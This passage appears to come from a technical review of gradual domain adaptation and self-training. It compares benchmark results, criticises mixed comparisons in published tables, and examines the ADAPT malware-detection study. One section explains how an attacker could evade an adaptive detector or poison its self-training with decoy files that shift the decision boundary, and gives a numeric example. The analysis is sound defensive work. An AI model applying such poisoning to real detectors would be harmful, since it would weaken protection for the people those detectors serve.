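He and colleagues compared gradual self-training with three one-step alignment methods. DANN trains an encoder against a discriminator, DeepCORAL matches the correlations between features, and DeepJDOT matches source and target examples by optimal transport. The gradual methods had two given intermediate domains, while the one-step methods had only the source and target because they have no built-in way to use other unlabelled data.

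The table shows target accuracy in per cent. It includes results for self-training and GOAT without given intermediate domains, which use the same data as the one-step methods. The best alignment method was DANN on Portraits and DeepJDOT elsewhere.

| Method | Given domains | Rotated MNIST, 45° | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-step alignment | 0 | 51.6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
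| Direct self-training | 0 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
| GOAT | 0 | 48.5 | 79.1 | 74.2 | 66.5 |
| Gradual self-training | 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| GOAT | 2 | 70.3 | 90.3 | 79.9 | 69.8 |

Gradual self-training led the best one-step method by 10 points on Rotated MNIST and 3 on Portraits. Its lead on Color-Shift MNIST was well within the margin of error, and it had no lead on Cover Type. He et al. write that gradual methods consistently outperform one-step methods. In this table, that is true of GOAT but not of plain gradual self-training.

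With equal data, however, alignment beat direct self-training on all four datasets, by 25 points on Color-Shift MNIST. GOAT without given intermediate domains clearly beat alignment only on Color-Shift MNIST, where straight-line interpolation happens to reproduce the true shift. Most of the gradual methods' lead on the other datasets therefore comes from the extra data.

A fairer test would also give the one-step methods the intermediate data, pooled with the target. Earlier experiments suggest the result would depend on the method. Pooling lowered self-training's score by 50 points on rotated digits, but it lowered alignment's precision by only 1.4 points in the driving experiment of Wulfmeier and colleagues.

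He et al. also ran CoVi, a one-step method that trains on blends of source and target images, on each pair of neighbouring domains in turn. With four given intermediate domains instead of none, its accuracy rose from 48.4% to 80.7% on Rotated MNIST and from 73.7% to 83.1% on Portraits. On Portraits, the choice of method hardly mattered once those four domains of real photographs from the intervening years were available, as gradual self-training reached 82.0% and GOAT 83.6%.

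The weak result on Cover Type probably has a different cause from the failures on digits. Direct adaptation fails on Rotated MNIST because the jump between domains is too large, and shorter steps fix this. On Cover Type, going from two given domains to four raised the accuracy of gradual self-training only from 66.9% to 67.7%. Overlapping classes are a more likely explanation there, since two kinds of forest can grow in very similar places. The mix of forest types may also change with distance from water, which would violate the assumption that class proportions stay constant. Accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

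### Why published scores cannot simply be ranked

Scores vary widely with the setup, even for one algorithm on one benchmark. The next table shows this for plain gradual self-training on Rotated MNIST, with 45-degree results from He and colleagues and 60-degree results from Kumar and colleagues.

| Total rotation | Rotation per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 45° | 50.3% |
| 45° | 15° | 61.6% |
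| 45° | 9° | 75.5% |
| 60°, source model trained without regularisation | about 2.6° | 83.8% |
| 60°, standard version | about 2.6° | 87.9% |

The larger rotation has higher scores, probably because its steps are much smaller, though the networks and the amounts of data also differ. Shi and Liu report 90.1% for the same algorithm on the 60-degree version.

*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* combines results from both versions of Rotated MNIST in one table. It lists FlowGDA at 97.0%, GOAT at 86.4% and gradual self-training at 83.8%. The gradual self-training figure matches the 60-degree ablation from 2020, while the GOAT figure matches the 45-degree test with four given domains and three generated ones per gap. GOAT beat gradual self-training by 10.9 points when He and colleagues ran both on the same four given domains, but the difference in this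 table is only 2.6 points.

GOAT's other scores in the table match its best result on each dataset, and those results came from different numbers of domains. The row for adversarial self-training instead lists 90.6% on Rotated MNIST and 84.8% on Portraits, below the 97.2% and 86.0% that Shi and Liu's best version reached. Against those higher figures, FlowGDA's reported lead of 6.4 points on Rotated MNIST disappears, and its lead on Portraits falls from 2.8 points to 1.6. Leaving out the 97.2% may be justified, because Shi and Liu used target labels to decide when to start adversarial training. But the table also omits dynamic weighting, which the FlowGDA paper cites and which has published scores of 97.6% and 87.1%.

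It is more useful to compare each method's gain from given domains within its own paper, where the network and the target stay the same. The figures below show this gain in percentage points over the same method without given domains. FlowGDA had six given domains and the others had four.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | +25.2 | +8.7 | +4.7 |
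| CoVi | +32.3 | +9.4 | not tested |
| GOAT | +37.9 | +9.4 | +3.2 |
| SWAT | +8.6 | +2.1 | −1.3 |
| FlowGDA | +4.4 | +6.7 | +4.5 |

Using the given intermediate domains helped every method on Portraits, which is the best evidence here that the approach works on real photographs. The gains tend to be smaller for methods that already do well without these domains. FlowGDA, for example, reached 92.6% on Rotated MNIST with no intermediate data, which left little room for improvement. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the domains' order from the effect of having more data. But the same domains in random order raised FlowGDA's accuracy on Portraits by less than a point, so most of its gain there came from the order.

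### Malware detection over months and years

Benchmarks like Portraits have a fixed target, but a malware detector has to keep working as new programs appear. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) tested self-training in this setting on Android apps, Windows programs and PDF files. The method, also called ADAPT, pseudo-labels each month's new files and retrains the detector on them and the original labelled data. It also trains on altered copies of the examples and blends of pairs, partly to make the model's confidence more reliable.

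ADAPT has separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless ("benign") files. If $\tau$ is a class's current threshold and $\mu$ is the model's average confidence this month when it predicts that class, the new threshold is

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \lambda \mu + (1-\lambda)\tau.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and an average confidence of 0.60, a threshold of 0.70 drops to 0.68. So as malware becomes harder to recognise, ADAPT accepts somewhat less certain examples of it.

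The table gives F1 scores in per cent for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of malware detected. The rival column shows the best of four other self-training methods, some of which use models other than XGBoost. The last column shows XGBoost retrained every month on true labels.

| Dataset | Labelled training data | Test period | No adaptation | Best rival | ADAPT | True labels |
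|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, Android | 2019 | July 2020 – December 2021 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph, Android | 2012 | July 2013 – December 2018 | 66.5 | 75.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| BODMAS, Windows | October – December 2019 | April – September 2020 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER, Windows | January 2018 | February – December 2018 | 92.3 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF | Two weeks in 2012 | Six weeks in 2012 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

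ADAPT improved XGBoost on every dataset, with by far the largest gains on the two Android datasets, where the unadapted model did worst. With a neural network instead of XGBoost, ADAPT reached 76.8% on APIGraph, ahead of the best competing method.

Alam and colleagues also tuned their method more realistically than most of the work on Portraits and MNIST. On four datasets, they chose the settings using labelled files from between the training and test periods. This requires some labels from after the training period, but none from the test period. For EMBER, they reused the BODMAS settings, and ADAPT still gained 1.2 points.

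Malware detection on Drebin remained poor even after adaptation. XGBoost missed 57% of the malware, down from 66%, and the version with true labels still missed 41%. Some of that malware may have differed too much from anything in earlier months (a jump), and some may have looked too much like benign apps (overlap).

Several rival methods made a good detector much worse. Adaptive Random Forest, which updates on one file at a time and does not keep the original training data, flagged 92% of the benign files in EMBER as malware. On the PDF files, it missed 80% of the malware, while XGBoost without adaptation missed 3%. The PDF data cover only a few weeks and drifted little, so a large shift probably did not cause the misses. Alam and colleagues attribute the EMBER result to the method's sensitivity to its threshold and to self-poisoning, in which a model trains on its own mistakes and reinforces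 them.

Keeping the original labels protects against this. When ADAPT retrained on pseudo-labels alone, it still beat the unadapted model on Drebin by 11 points in the first year. On APIGraph, its lead in the first 18 months was less than a point, and over a longer period its average F1 fell to 61.2%, below the unadapted model's 66.5%. The 2020 theorem that Alam and colleagues rely on gives no useful guarantee over such a period, because its bound at least doubles at every step and the APIGraph test has 66 monthly steps.

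A few true labels helped far more than pseudo-labels. On Drebin, XGBoost reached 62.5% with labels for 50 randomly chosen apps a month, and 81.3% with labels for the 50 apps whose predictions were least certain. Adding ADAPT to the second method raised accuracy only to 81.7%. The exact gain over pseudo-labels is doubtful, because 81.3% is also well above the 68.3% for retraining on every true label, so the two experiments must differ in some other way. This doesn't affect the comparison between random and uncertain apps.

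### Why missed malware outnumbers false alarms

Alam and colleagues argue that malware drifts more than benign software, since its authors keep changing it to avoid detection. They extend the 2020 analysis by giving each class its own shift. If $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the current model's losses on malware and benign files, and $\Delta_m$ and $\Delta_b$ are the distances the two classes move, the error rates on the next domain are at most

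$$\frac{L_m}{1-R\Delta_m} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{L_b}{1-R\Delta_b}.$$

Suppose both losses are 0.02, $R\Delta_m = 0.8$ and $R\Delta_b = 0.2$. The upper limit is then 10% for missed malware and 2.5% for false alarms. These limits allow missed malware to increase faster than false alarms, but don't prove that it will.

The unadapted models missed malware at a higher rate than they flagged benign software. On Drebin, the unadapted XGBoost missed 66% of malware and flagged 0.7% of benign apps. Part of this gap must come from the rarity of malware, which made up only 9% of the training data, because a model trained on few examples of a class tends to predict it too rarely. But on EMBER, which has nearly equal numbers of both classes, the unadapted model still missed 11% of malware while flagging less than 4% of benign files.

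ADAPT treats the two kinds of pseudo-label differently. For XGBoost, tuning set the starting confidence threshold at 0.97 for benign files and 0.70 for malware. The lower malware threshold brings more of the changed malware into training, but also more benign files mislabeled as malware. On APIGraph, ADAPT cut the share of missed malware from 43% to 22% and raised the false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 2.3%. At those rates, it would detect roughly 2,800 more malicious apps across the whole test set and raise roughly 2,300 more false alarms. Wrong malware labels became more common over time, especially after four years.

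The class proportions also changed, although the 2020 theorem requires them to stay constant. Malware fell from 9.3% of the Drebin training data to 3.9% of the test data. This lowers F1 even if the detector's error rates stay the same, because a smaller share of its alarms are correct. At the unadapted model's average error rates, the effect is only about 3 points, so most of the drop in F1 on Drebin has other causes. In the PDF data, the share of malware nearly tripled, from 4.6% to 13.0%, and every version of ADAPT still scored above 97%. A change in proportions seems to do little harm when the classes remain easy to separate.

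### When an adversary shapes the drift

The malware in these datasets already reflects its writers' efforts to avoid detection, but none of them was trying to defeat ADAPT. Alam and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks on their method, and they list evasion and poisoning among its limitations.

An attacker who knows that a detector adapts can keep malware recognisable for months and then change it all at once by more than the margin. The attacker can also make malware more like benign software until their features overlap. Small steps then no longer help, because the features no longer show which files are harmful.

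A classifier can still flag malware from a family it has not seen, however. Alam and colleagues also trained a version of ADAPT to recognise malware families, and tested it on EMBER files from families absent from the training data. For the five most common new families each month, it classified 9.8% of the files as benign. It assigned the rest to known families, which is wrong but still flags them as malware.

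*Poisoning*, in which the attacker plants files in the unlabelled data, is a greater concern for self-training than for a fixed model. In the earlier one-dimensional example, benign files lie on [0, 1] and malware on [3, 4], with the boundary midway between them at 2. The attacker submits a decoy at 1.9. The model labels it benign, retrains, and moves the boundary to 2.45. Further decoys at 2.4 and 2.6 move it to 2.7 and then to 2.8. Malware at 3 now has to move only 0.2 to pass as benign, instead of 1.

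The decoys can be harmless programs, so an analyst who checked them would confirm their labels. A confidence filter would reject decoys this close to the boundary, so the attacker would have to advance more slowly. Keeping the original labelled data stops the boundary from passing 3 but does not restore the margin.

An attacker could also exploit ADAPT's low threshold for malware by uploading harmless apps that look slightly malicious. ADAPT could then learn to treat similar apps as malware, and with enough false alarms users might switch the detector off. Alam and colleagues defend the low threshold on the grounds that the makers of benign apps have no reason to evade a detector, but that reasoning overlooks attackers who upload harmless apps to cause false alarms.

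### Drift without adaptation

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a broader benchmark of natural changes over time. Its six tasks are to classify yearbook portraits by gender, identify land use in satellite images, predict whether a hospital patient will die, predict from the same records whether a patient will be readmitted within 15 days, sort news headlines by topic, and sort research preprints by field from their titles. The main test trains a model on labelled data up to a certain date and scores it on later data.

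On average, performance was 20% lower on the later data than on held-out data from the training period. The 13 methods tested included ordinary training, methods that look for patterns shared across time windows, and continual learning, which updates a model while trying to preserve what it has learned. None of the specialized methods did substantially better than ordinary training.

The results from Yao and colleagues are not evidence against gradual adaptation. The methods they describe do not include gradual self-training, and in the main test they learn only from labelled past data, without unlabelled data from the later years. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model extrapolates. The 20% drop is also not typical of deployed systems, because Yao and colleagues selected datasets with substantial drops. They also left out sudden shifts, so the figure does not apply to those.

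The ADAPT experiments are closer to the missing test, since their models do update on unlabelled data from each new month. Some of the Wild-Time tasks could support a similar test. For example, the yearbook portraits after 1970 could serve as a chain of unlabelled domains, although the fall in accuracy to 60.6% on the longer chain in the 2020 experiments suggests adapting along it would be difficult.

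Other tasks violate the conditions for gradual adaptation. To protect patients' privacy, the hospital records give each admission date only as a three-year range. The training data end in 2013, so a gradual method could take only two steps, to 2014–2016 and then to 2017–2019. The data could change sharply at each step even if medical practice changed smoothly. New treatments could also change the labelling rule by making patients with the same diagnosis more likely to survive.

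The preprint titles contain a clear example of a changed rule. Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" was first a popular keyword in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. Suppose 80% of titles with this phrase belong to security in the training data and only 30% do a decade later. A model that keeps labeling these titles "security" drops from 80% to 30% accuracy on them. If the wording has not changed, its pseudo-labels will repeat the old label at every step, however short the steps are.

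A well-known failure outside the benchmark may have had a similar cause. A model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches worked very well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted twice the actual incidence. If people had begun to search for flu more often without being ill, researchers could have detected the error from counts of real cases but not from the search data alone.

### Large pretrained models

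Most experiments with gradual self-training use small models trained on the task's own data. Kumar and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers, as did the FlowGDA experiments, and He and colleagues used one with four. Alam and colleagues used decision trees and small neural networks. These results provide little evidence about large models pretrained on broad collections of images or text, which many developers now start from.

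Pretraining could make gradual adaptation less necessary, because a model that has learned from photographs of many periods may classify portraits from 1970 correctly without adaptation. One hint of this is that Schapiro and Zhao's larger network, without adaptation, beat the 2020 result for gradual self-training on Portraits. Pretraining could equally make gradual adaptation work better, because more of the first pseudo-labels would be right.

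The closest evidence comes from the earlier tests of networks trained on ImageNet, in which several test-time adaptation methods scored lower than the unadapted model on long streams. The images in those streams were artificially corrupted with effects such as noise and blur, so the results do not show how a large model would perform over years of natural change.

A convincing test would compare the unadapted pretrained model with one-step and gradual adaptation on the same naturally drifting data, all of it newer than the pretraining data. The yearbook photographs have been public since 2015, so the training data of a model pretrained on web images may already include them. Among the problems that arise in practice, pretraining seems most likely to help with jumps between domains, because a broad model may recognise inputs on both sides of the gap. If the labelling rule changed after the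 pretraining data were collected, the model cannot have learned the new rule from them.
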